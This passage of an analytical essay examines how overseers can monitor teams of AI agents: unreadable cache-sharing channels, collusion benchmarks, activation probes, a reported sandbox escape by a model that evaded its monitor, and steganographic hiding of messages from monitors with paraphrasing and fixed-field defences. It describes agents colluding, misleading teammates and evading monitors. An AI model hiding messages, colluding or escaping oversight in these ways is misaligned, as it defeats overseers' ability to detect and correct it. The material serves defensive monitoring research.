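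*KVMARK* (2026) describes LatentMAS, a system in which the sending agent passes its full cache from every layer to the receiver. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that this cache includes reasoning that the sender carried out in vectors and never put into words. The receiver can therefore use this unwritten reasoning.

Sharing caches is faster than exchanging text because the sender doesn't have to write a message one token at a time and the receiver doesn't have to process it. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trained a network to translate caches between different models, which was on average 2.5 times faster than exchanging text and about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, used a much smaller translator and reported a speed 8.5 times that of text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026)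 needed no training and cut the wait for the receiving model's first token by a factor of up to 12.2.

After this change, people can no longer read the board. The system could save every cache, but a person who opened one would see only numbers. Translating each cache into text would bring back much of the delay, and the translation could leave out something the receiving agent used.

A board may also stay in use but stop being informative. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) describes systems in which an agent sends a short visible message along with its full cache. A monitor would see a normal-looking conversation while most of the information passed through the cache. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark for checking that nobody has tampered with a cache in transit. The watermark would help with attribution, but it would not help a monitor interpret the cache.

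For now, this mostly concerns organisations that run their own models. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that passing hidden states requires access to the internals of both models. Customers who use a model through a company's interface do not usually have that access, though the company does. The survey recommends vectors only where developers can interpret the channel well enough to debug it. Oversight requires at least that level of interpretability, so an operator who depends on a readable board should have agents communicate in text despite the delay.

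### Task lists and mailboxes in commercial products

At the end of 2026, the main commercial coding agents still coordinate in text, but not all in one place. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, that combines a shared task list with direct messages. A lead agent creates tasks, which the other agents claim and mark as completed, and a lock stops two agents from claiming the same task. The list shows who is doing what, but agents discuss the work in messages, and each agent has its own mailbox file.

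In the product's auto mode, a classifier reviews every message before delivery and can block it. If an agent reports that the user has approved something, the classifier treats that report as unverified. Customers can add their own checks, which run when an agent creates or completes a task and can block either action. These features are similar to PatchBoard's check before acceptance, though the classifier has to judge free text.

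Claude Code's records of a session are weaker than its checks. The task list remains after the session, but Claude Code deletes the team's directory, including the mailboxes, so an investigator would probably have to reconstruct the conversation from individual agents' transcripts. Some entries could also mislead a monitor. An agent in planning mode must ask the lead to approve its plan, but the software approves the request automatically on arrival, without the lead's review, so the approval is not evidence that anyone checked the plan.

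Separate Claude Code sessions on the same machine can also message each other outside the task list. Anthropic (2026) introduced this feature in August 2026, and Claude can send these messages on its own initiative. The feature is on by default wherever the software supports it. Someone who monitors only a team's task list and mailboxes could therefore miss messages to or from sessions outside the team.

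OpenAI offers developers a main agent that creates subagents, sends them messages and combines their results. If the task involves files, all the agents share one file system, which they could use as a workspace. A live event stream shows developers when the main agent creates, messages or interrupts a subagent, but it can omit the messages' contents. Developers can inspect each subagent's saved history afterwards and look up which agent ran a command. These tools are better for reconstructing a failure than for stopping one. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide for its coding agent Codex, describes a similar arrangement in which users can open each subagent's thread and the main agent collects the results.

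## How monitors read the workspace, and how well they detect collusion

Saved histories and event streams give a monitor a lot to read, and it has to pick out the entries that matter. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitorability as how well overseers can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A monitor of an agent team can draw on what the agents write, what they do, and what happens inside the models.

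In the password example, a monitor reading the board could find the coder's request to skip test 4. On a busy board, this monitor would usually be a language model that scores how suspicious each entry is. Another monitor could ignore the board and try an expired reset link in the finished shop. If the link opens the account, the team has failed at its task, whatever the agents wrote. An operator with access to the agents' model could also check its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for a pattern that colluding agents showed in earlier tests.

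### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a board holds 10,000 entries, 10 of which involve collusion. A monitor flags 90 per cent of the collusive entries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It catches 9 of the 10 but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless entries, so only 9 of about 109 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are real.

More generally, if a share p of the entries is bad, and the monitor flags a share d of the bad entries and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. If the monitor caught all 10 bad entries, still only 10 of its 110 alarms would be real. If it caught 9 but flagged only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, 9 of its 19 alarms would be real.

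A second, more expensive monitor could recheck the 109 flagged entries. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would confirm about eight real alarms and one false one. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but two language models reading the same text would probably misclassify the same entries. The second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the result of running the test that the agents reported as passed.

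Researchers often summarise a monitor's accuracy by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor with a high AUROC can still be of little use on a board where collusion is rare, so an operator needs to know how many bad cases it catches at a false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle.

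### Measuring collusion by its results

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compared what agents write with what they do. They used Terrarium, the blackboard testbed, to give teams three kinds of task:

- In Jira, agents acting for software engineers each claim a ticket or skip. The team earns points for every ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones. It loses points if an engineer lacks the skill or time, or if two engineers claim the same ticket.
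- In Hospital, agents for different departments schedule patients, and another agent moves supplies between hospitals. The team earns points for completing each patient's treatment quickly and loses them when supplies run out.
- In Meeting, agents agree on times for meetings around private commitments.

Each task has an explicit scoring formula F, so the researchers can calculate how far a team fell short of what its designers intended. They call a coalition S of two or more agents Δ-collusive if

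F(x*) − F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ,

where x* is the best set of choices for the whole team, x_S is what the coalition chose and x_rest is a baseline for everyone else's choices. Agents rarely find the true optimum, so in practice x* is the result of an ordinary run without collusion. If an ordinary run earns 100 points and the coalition's choices bring the total down to 88, the coalition is Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 12.

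Two incompetent agents that lowered the team's score by 12 points would also meet this definition. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they infer collusion from behaviour, not intent, so a shortfall is a reason to investigate a team but doesn't prove that it colluded.

They also measured coalition advantage, which shows who bore the loss. An agent's regret is the number of extra points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. If each colluder could have gained 2 more points and each of the others 5, the coalition advantage is 3.

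This measure can reveal collusion that an overseer who checks only the team's total would miss. In Hospital, the researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without harming the overall result. When such a coalition included the agent that controlled supplies, it usually gained an advantage while the team's overall regret stayed in the same range as an honest team's. Coalitions of departments alone did worse because they had fewer choices to exploit, so it makes sense to pay closer attention to agents that control shared resources.

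Outside a benchmark, it is hard to know what a good result would have been, because nobody can calculate the optimal implementation of, say, a password reset. An operator could instead slip in occasional tasks with known answers, or check specific requirements, such as whether reset links expire after fifteen minutes.

### A private channel for two agents

The main experiment tested whether agents would collude if they had somewhere private to talk. Nakamura and colleagues chose two agents at random and gave them a channel that the others couldn't read. They described the channel neutrally, without mentioning collusion. They compared each team's behaviour on the same problem with and without the channel, using 19 models and ten versions of the problem for each model. In a separate condition, they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for collusion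 from 0 to 5.

| Effect of the private channel | Pair not told to collude | Pair told to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose by any amount | 57.89% of models (11 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |
| Text score rose by at least one point | 10.53% of models (2 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

The main text of *COLOSSEUM* interprets the middle column as evidence of collusion that a reader of the text would miss, but a rise in advantage for 11 of 19 models is close to what chance would produce. If the channel made no difference, random variation would raise the advantage for about half the models, and for 11 or more about 32 per cent of the time. The rows also use different standards, since any rise in advantage counts but the text score has to rise by a full point.

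The significance tests in the appendix, however, show that the private channel reliably changed what the agents wrote, but not that it changed what they did. Across the 19 models, the text score rose by an average of 0.51, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71 (p = 0.00002). Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19 (p = 0.248), so there may have been no effect. The appendix accordingly describes the unprompted collusion mainly as an attempt made in words.

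Even that claim may be too strong. In the published example, one agent claims a task that suits it, suggests a cheaper one for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. A good colleague would do the same, but here the other agents can't see the exchange. On the judge's scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a half-point rise may be only weak evidence of collusion.

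One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show an effect in its actions. When Nakamura and colleagues retested it on 50 versions of the problem, the channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (p = 0.022) but the text score by only 0.13. They picked it because it had stood out in the first round, and they treat the result as exploratory. If the 50 versions include the original ten, the estimate is probably too high.

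The effect was much clearer when the researchers told the pair to collude, since chance would produce 15 or more rises out of 19 only about 1 per cent of the time. But the models that wrote the most collusive messages didn't reliably gain the most. Agents running on Kimi-K2 planned to collude and then passed over choices that would have benefited them, even when they could choose before everyone else. The researchers call this "collusion on paper". For a monitor, such a plan is useful evidence about the agents, but it doesn't necessarily mean they did any damage.

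The text scores themselves are reasonably good. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with theirs on the simple question of whether collusion occurred. The correlation was only 0.37 and 0.42 on two questions about tampering with or manipulating other agents. The people also agreed less with each other on those questions, which suggests that it is hard for anyone to tell persuasion from manipulation.

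The researchers acknowledge that the private channel gave the pair more room to communicate as well as secrecy, and either could explain a change in behaviour. Giving the pair an extra channel everyone could read would separate the two effects. Each task involved a single decision, so the experiment provides little evidence about plans that unfold over days, and most teams ran on one model throughout. The researchers always knew which agents might be colluding, whereas a real monitor would have to work that out.

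### Posting private messages on the public board

In a follow-up experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested whether reading the private channel would help. They told pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to collude on the Jira task, and ran each of 40 versions of the problem with and without an auditor. The auditor, another copy of the same model, read the pair's private messages and posted a report on the public board if it found the agents dividing up tasks.

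Average coalition advantage fell from 3.799 to 0.417 with the audit (p = 0.014). The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.7 to 6.1, so the audit probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. No human had to respond, because the other agents could read the reports. The result doesn't show whether the colluders gave up or the other agents worked around them.

This is the most direct evidence that moving private coordination onto a readable board can reduce collusion, though it comes from one model and one task. It also depends on the auditor having access to the private channel, which an overseer lacks when coverage fails. Every pair had orders to collude, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. The auditor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not it harmed anyone, so it might also have flagged many of the harmless pairs in the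 earlier experiment.

Other experiments looked at agents that mislead their teammates. In Meeting, several agents repeated the false claim that a colleague was away all week. In most arrangements of who could talk to whom, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, although the team's score was affected less. Showing every agent a correct record of the colleague's availability that nobody could alter reduced acceptance of the claim from 8 of 40 cases to none. A board could provide the same protection with a field that only the calendar software can write to.

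Persuasion had less consistent effects. Colluders tried presenting bad advice as helpful, claiming authority, or offering favours. On average, bad advice and claims of authority each helped the coalition in five of the nine combinations of model and network, and favours helped in three. With five runs per combination, these differences could easily be noise. The researchers nevertheless conclude that persuasion generally helped the coalition and that bad advice was the most dependable tactic.

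### Reading activations

When agents collude without writing anything incriminating, a monitor may still find evidence in the model's activations by using a probe, which is a small classifier. Researchers train the probe on activations from labelled examples, such as messages by colluding and honest agents, and it then scores each new message.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) built NARCBench, a benchmark for testing probes on whole teams. They trained the probes on committee discussions covering 50 scenarios, then tested them on different tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news coverage. The hardest task for a text monitor was a blackjack game in which colluding agents counted cards and signalled to each other in public.

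In the blackjack game, the best method for each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Language models reading the transcripts couldn't tell colluding games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of the signals. When Rose and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet examples of the committee discussions they had used to train the probes, it caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

A team monitor has to combine the agents' scores without knowing which agents are colluding. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. One approach is to calculate, for every group, how much more likely the observed scores would be if that group were colluding than if nobody were, and then take the highest ratio or an average. Rose and colleagues know of no method that is best in every case, and in their tests no rule did best on every task. A rule based on finding one very high score works well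 for a single obvious colluder, but could miss four agents whose scores are all slightly raised.

A monitor that runs 100 independent checks on an honest team, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 63 per cent chance of raising at least one. To limit this risk, the monitor can keep a running value that starts at 1. After each round, it multiplies the value by the probability of the new scores if the team is colluding, divided by their probability if the team is honest. If it raises an alarm only when the value reaches 100, the chance that it will ever flag an honest team is at most 1 per cent, however long it runs. Ratios of 4, 5 and 6 in three successive rounds would trigger an alarm, since their product is 120.

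This guarantee requires an accurate model of how honest agents score, and confirming collusion takes longer than it would with a single check planned in advance. The guarantee also doesn't strictly hold if the monitor picks the most suspicious group after seeing the scores. It still suits a board well, because the board keeps growing and someone has to decide repeatedly whether to step in.

Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on other researchers' experiments, in which agents colluded without being told to. In one of these, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a reader would have found almost no evidence of it. The probes carried over only partly to these experiments, perhaps because they had learned to recognize agents following instructions to collude.

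### What the probes respond to

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested that possibility with 2,500 committee discussions between Qwen3-14B agents. In each discussion, three to eight agents talked in public for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a worse one. In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents had a secret instruction to steer the committee toward the worse option. In 300 others, they received the same instruction with a note saying they had decided to refuse, and they did refuse. In other discussions, agents coordinated privately for honest reasons or openly preferred the worse option.

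The refusers matter because earlier tests compared agents ordered to collude only with agents that had no such orders, so a probe could do well by recognising the orders. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe by the NARCBench method, and it couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt and tested AcMAS, another published detector, which flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers.

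A new probe, trained on examples that included refusers, separated them from colluders perfectly, but the note about refusing could have given them away. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the text the model processed, and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. With two other models and on a second task about code review, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing the text also gives the probe unfamiliar inputs, which may account for part of the drop, but most of the probe's apparent accuracy came from detecting that someone had told the agent to collude.

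Earlier results also looked good because monitors scored discussions after the vote, when the transcript already included the result. A rule that flagged any discussion with a vote for the worse option reached an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, that rule had no votes to check, and the language models that judged the transcripts dropped from 0.97 to 0.67. A monitor meant to stop harm has to work before the vote, so tests should score it then.

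The table shows how well the monitors performed before the vote. I calculated the last column with the base-rate formula, assuming that one discussion in 1,000 involves collusion.

| Monitor | AUROC | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probe | 0.76 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.68 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Better of two language model judges | 0.67 | 25% | 2.4% |
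| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 0.91 | 45% | 4.3% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 0.99 | 86% | 7.9% |

The text monitors did badly partly because, in 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option every agent had supported in every round, and it caught only 5 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Honest agents sometimes support the worse option too, so an agent's position isn't enough to identify collusion.

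These silent attempts mostly failed. Only 19 per cent of successful attempts left no public argument for the worse option. Colluders who need other agents' votes usually have to persuade them, so a board should contain more evidence when a coalition needs help from honest agents than when it can do the damage alone.

To find out whether activations reflect an agent's own decision, the researchers instructed agents to collude but let them choose whether to comply. A probe trained on agents that joined and agents that refused still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was removed, which is some evidence that activations reflect the decision itself. With more honest examples in its training data, this probe caught 45 per cent of attempts, as shown in the table. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

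In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained a version of the model to collude, instead of giving the agents an instruction, and used it for some members of the committee. The probe trained with refusers distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold set on the earlier discussions, however, it flagged every colluding committee and 21 per cent of those with honestly trained agents. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of the colluding committees. An operator who uses a probe on new agents would therefore have to set a new threshold using examples of their honest work.

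Agents that know about a probe may also be harder to catch. Telling every agent that a monitor was watching reduced detection from 87 to 71 per cent, and telling the colluders to evade the monitor reduced detection to 55 per cent. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, because all the scores had shifted downward. The study did not include agents trained to evade the probe, which would be a harder test.

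Probes are still useful where an operator can't see the instruction, for example when an attacker has slipped one into a file that an agent reads. But they need access to the model's internals, and they can fail where reading the agents' messages works. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to another team's recordings of agents that colluded without being told to, it did no better than chance. A classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents had discussed the collusion in the channel.

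### Reasoning that models do not write down

The latest tests by the UK's AISI suggest that reading what models write will reveal less over time. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

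凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

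Other researchers see the same trend. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) link this ability to better pretraining and some changes in architecture. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

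Monitoring a model's actions does not fully replace reading its reasoning. The institute placed models in simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, and had a monitor check their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

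As agents become able to do more reasoning without writing it down, they can do more between entries on a shared board. A coder that has to work through a repair in writing may post its half-finished ideas so that others can help. A more capable coder could plan the whole repair silently and post only that test 4 now passes. A monitor could understand that entry but couldn't tell from it whether the coder had fixed the fault or found a way around the test.

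Operators can require agents to attach evidence that a monitor can check directly, such as the changed code and the test output. DeLM already stores copies of the files that agents attach to their entries. Operators could also require a written explanation, which would help people follow the work but would be weaker evidence because the agent chooses what to put in it.

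## Hidden messages in text that everyone can read

An agent's posted explanation can also contain a second message that only some readers know how to find. Steganography means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary. The standard model for it is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read everything, so they have to agree on the plan in text that looks harmless to him. On a shared workspace, colluding agents correspond to the prisoners and the monitor to the warden.

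### What a reader can detect

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden sees a message x and has to decide whether it came from P, the distribution of ordinary messages, or from Q, the distribution of messages that carry something hidden. The relative entropy measures how far apart the two are, in bits:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

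where the sum runs over all possible messages. It is zero if hiding a message makes no difference to how often each text appears. Suppose honest agents open half their entries with a greeting, and colluding agents open 60 per cent of theirs with one. If nothing else differs, the relative entropy is about 0.03 bits per entry.

Let ε be the relative entropy, α the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of missing a hidden message. Reducing a message to a yes-or-no verdict cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so

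α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε.

If the warden never raises a false alarm, α is 0 and the left side becomes log₂(1/β). The chance of a miss is therefore at least 2^(−ε).

With ε = 0.01 bits, a monitor that reads one entry and raises no false alarms will miss a hidden message at least 99.3 per cent of the time. But the relative entropies of independent entries add up, so the minimum miss rate falls to 50 per cent over 100 such entries (1 bit in total) and to 2^(−10), or about 0.1 per cent, over 1,000 (10 bits). This is a good reason to keep a long log and test it as a whole.

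The miss rate of 0.001 is only a mathematical lower bound, so an operator should not expect to reach it. A monitor that must never accuse an honest agent can flag only text that no honest agent would write. It therefore misses all colluders who keep to text an honest agent might have written, however long the log is. If the monitor can tolerate a small, fixed rate of false alarms, the miss rate of the best possible test shrinks roughly as 2^(−εn) as the number of log entries, n, grows.

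That test requires independent entries and exact knowledge of both distributions, but entries on a board are replies to one another, and nobody knows exactly what an honest team would have written. Cachin warned that the value of his model depends on how accurately it describes real data. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) consider this a basic obstacle with language models, because collecting a sample of clean text requires already knowing which texts are clean.

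### How much a long log can hide

A longer log gives colluders more text to hide messages in, but it also gives the monitor more evidence. Under the square-root law, which holds under certain conditions, the amount colluders can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the amount of text. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example that a cover four times as large can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk.

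As colluders use a smaller share of the entries, the evidence in each entry falls faster than that share. If they use a small share q, the relative entropy per entry is roughly proportional to q², so the total over n entries is roughly proportional to nq². Using 10 entries out of 100 therefore leaves about as much evidence as using 100 out of 10,000, so a log 100 times longer hides only 10 times as much. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* applied this square root law to single covers and tested it on three real hiding methods.

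Operators of language model agents shouldn't rely on this law. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points out that the hidden capacity grows in direct proportion to the length of the text if the sender can imitate ordinary messages perfectly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* describes this as unlikely for digital media, since neither side knows the source of the covers perfectly. That argument is weaker for language models, because a model computes the probability of each word it might write next. A sender that can read those probabilities knows much more about ordinary text than anyone knows about ordinary photographs.

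### Rewriting entries before other agents read them

A warden can also change messages. In the twentieth century, a postal censor altered a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor kept the meaning but removed whatever the exact word was meant to signal. An operator can do the same by having a separate language model paraphrase every scratchpad entry before it reaches the other agents.

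A few changes to the text may be enough to disrupt a hidden message if the colluders don't share a secret key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, showed that the number of errors needed to do this grows no faster than the square root of the text's length, so spreading a message over more text makes it less robust. The result doesn't cover agents that already share a key.

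In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested rewriting as a defence against messages hidden in the wording of answers from two small open models. Before applying any defence, they checked that each message could be recovered. Subtle messages held one to four bits each, while dense ones held about one bit per token. They compared rewriting every answer with rewriting only those flagged by a detector, whose only inputs were the question and the answer.

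| When the system rewrites an answer | Subtle messages stopped | Dense messages stopped | Honest answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags it | 72 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a detector with few false alarms flags it | 1 of 104 | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

"Stopped" means the intended receiver could not recover the whole message, so parts of some messages may have got through. The detector had an AUROC of 0.99 for dense messages but only 0.73 for subtle ones, which fits the theory that hiding less leaves less evidence. A better rewriter would hardly help in the last row, because almost none of the subtle messages reached it. An operator worried about short signals should rewrite everything or use another defence.

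Dimgba and Williams also hid messages in invisible characters. A fixed rule that removed those characters stopped all 104 messages without changing the visible text. The rule takes little enough computation to apply to every entry, although an operator should first check that it doesn't damage legitimate text in other languages.

Rewriting every entry adds a model call, and therefore a delay, to each one, and it can introduce errors. In a follow-up test, 16 rewritten honest answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals on an automated scale, but that doesn't mean every fact or line of code was preserved. A coding team needs exact file names, error messages and test numbers, so the rewriter would have to copy these unchanged, and any part it copies could still carry a hidden signal.

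Even a perfect paraphrase preserves the agent's choice of what to report. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) proved that the hidden capacity left after ideal paraphrasing can be as large as the semantic entropy, which measures how many meanings the agent could have expressed. If an agent can choose freely among eight equally suitable things to report, the choice can carry up to 3 bits. Removing those bits would require changing the meaning, which could leave agents with conflicting accounts of the work. The rewriter also can't always tell an innocent choice from a signal, because the agent may have been responding to an event the rewriter didn't see.

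### Replacing free text with fixed fields

Fixed fields limit both what an agent can say and how it can say it. If each entry has three fields with four options each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible entries, so an entry can carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A free-text entry of 200 tokens, with one spare bit of choice in each token, can carry 200 hidden bits. Switching to fields would reduce the maximum by 97 per cent.

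The 6 bits include the honest content. If the monitor can check two of the fields against test results, a colluder who hides a message in them risks telling an obvious lie, which leaves the 2 bits in the remaining field. A program such as PatchBoard's kernel can enforce the format, but it also has to control spacing and field order, since variation in either would add capacity.

Fixed fields don't close the channel completely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the structured parameters of tool calls among the places where agents could embed signals. At 6 bits per entry, 1,000 entries can carry 6,000 bits, so an operator may also need to limit how often agents post. Even a few bits can be enough for some collusion. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes scenarios for testing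 detectors in which colluders typically have to pass only one to three bits per round, for instance to settle which of them should win an auction.

Fixed fields restrict useful communication more than paraphrasing does. In the password example, the tester could select "test 4" and "failed", but could not explain that an old link still opened the account unless someone had foreseen that fault. Adding a free-text field marked "other" would restore most of the capacity for hidden messages. As a compromise, agents could write explanations that only the monitor and human developers can read, while the other agents receive only the fields. This works best for routine handovers, where designers can list the options in advance. Agents diagnosing an unfamiliar fault together probably need free text.

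### How models come to hide messages

Motwani and colleagues use the term "secret collusion" for agents working together against the system's rules and hiding this in innocent-looking messages. They show that a scoring system can encourage it without anyone intending to. Suppose an agent earns 8 points for working honestly and 10 for colluding, but loses 5 if a monitor catches it colluding. Open collusion then earns 5 points, less than honest work, while collusion that the monitor can't see earns the full 10. Training on this score would favour hiding, even if nobody had ever mentioned it to the agents.

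About 26 per cent of the time, GPT-4 agents in experiments by Motwani and colleagues passed a hidden message without alerting an overseer. In a separate case study, a GPT-4 agent had inside information about companies and instructions not to share it. It refused to advise a user based on that information until the researchers supplied background knowledge that the agent and the user had in common and the overseer apparently lacked. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from models of that time, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

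Yohan Mathew and colleagues took this further in 2025 and found, in Ghanem's summary, that hidden signalling emerged from badly specified rewards and could survive paraphrasing. According to Dimgba and Williams, they produced it both by updating the models' weights and by giving the models feedback in their prompts. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes from this that two models trained against a paraphraser can still signal covertly if the training pressure is strong enough. It suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one, in the hope that signals adapted to the first won't survive the second. An operator could likewise keep the paraphraser used on a board out of the agents' training.

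More recent models can hide short messages when told to, but they vary in how well they find them. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, collected 7,200 texts in which Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash had tried to hide a message. In 168 of them, the model meant to read the message failed, although a checking program could reconstruct it. A failed attempt to decode a scratchpad entry is therefore weak evidence that it contains no hidden message.

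The choice of monitor model can also matter a great deal. On one set of 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT 19 and Claude 1. A monitor that runs on a different model from the agents may therefore miss messages that the agents read easily. But on another set of 72 texts, instructions on how to extract the messages raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30.

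### Detection without access to the models

When several companies' agents use the same board, none of the companies can inspect the others' models. Ghanem's paper, from August 2026, designs a detector for this case. It uses only the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, and it doesn't assume that the monitor knows the code. The detector combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether an agent's messages predict outcomes across many runs, such as who wins an auction
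- whether the link between agents and outcomes is stronger than it would be if someone shuffled the agents' identities
- whether the wording differs from what is normal for the task
- whether the timing of messages and actions forms a pattern
- whether the sequence and content of tool calls are unusual.

The operator sets the alarm threshold by running honest teams and choosing a score that only 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, of those runs exceed. The planned tests cover a procurement auction, a ring of reviewers who inflate one another's scores, and code review. Teams have 4, 8 or 16 agents, of which none, a quarter or half collude, and the monitor sees all, half or a quarter of the record. Between rounds, an adversary that knows how the detector works changes its code to avoid detection.

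Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works. The paper labels all the detection rates in its results tables as placeholders that show the expected pattern, so they are not evidence for the detector. What the paper does establish is a limit on any detector of this kind. At a false-alarm rate of α, the share of hidden messages it catches is at most

α + √(ε/2),

where ε is again the relative entropy, this time in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If ε is 0.005, the square root is 0.05, so a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can catch at most 6 per cent. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and each message contributes separately to the evidence, the limit falls to 3.5 per cent.

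The limit rises as evidence accumulates. For 100 independent entries with the same ε, the total is 0.5 nats and the limit is 51 per cent. Colluders can keep the evidence in any one session low by spreading a message over several. To counter this, Ghanem suggests linking each agent's records across sessions. That requires stable agent identities, so attribution matters for detecting hidden messages as well as for assigning responsibility afterwards.

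*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reports measured results for a monitor with much more access. The monitor detected collusion in simulated auctions with an AUROC of 0.993 when the agents ran on the same family of models, and 0.854 when they ran on different families. It read the vectors that passed between the models and compared each decision with a matched run without collusion. A company that sees only other companies' text on a board would have neither the vectors nor the matched runs.

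### Telling shorthand from deliberate hiding

Agents can also develop a shorthand without meaning to hide anything, as OpenAI's agents did on their message boards in 2026. Strange wording isn't reliable evidence that agents are hiding something, and a deliberately hidden message may look normal.

Anwar and colleagues avoid judging the wording by measuring who can use the message. They give the same message to the intended receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and compare how much it helps each of them with a task. The difference is the steganographic gap:

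gap = (receiver's score with the message − without it) − (sentinel's score with the message − without it).

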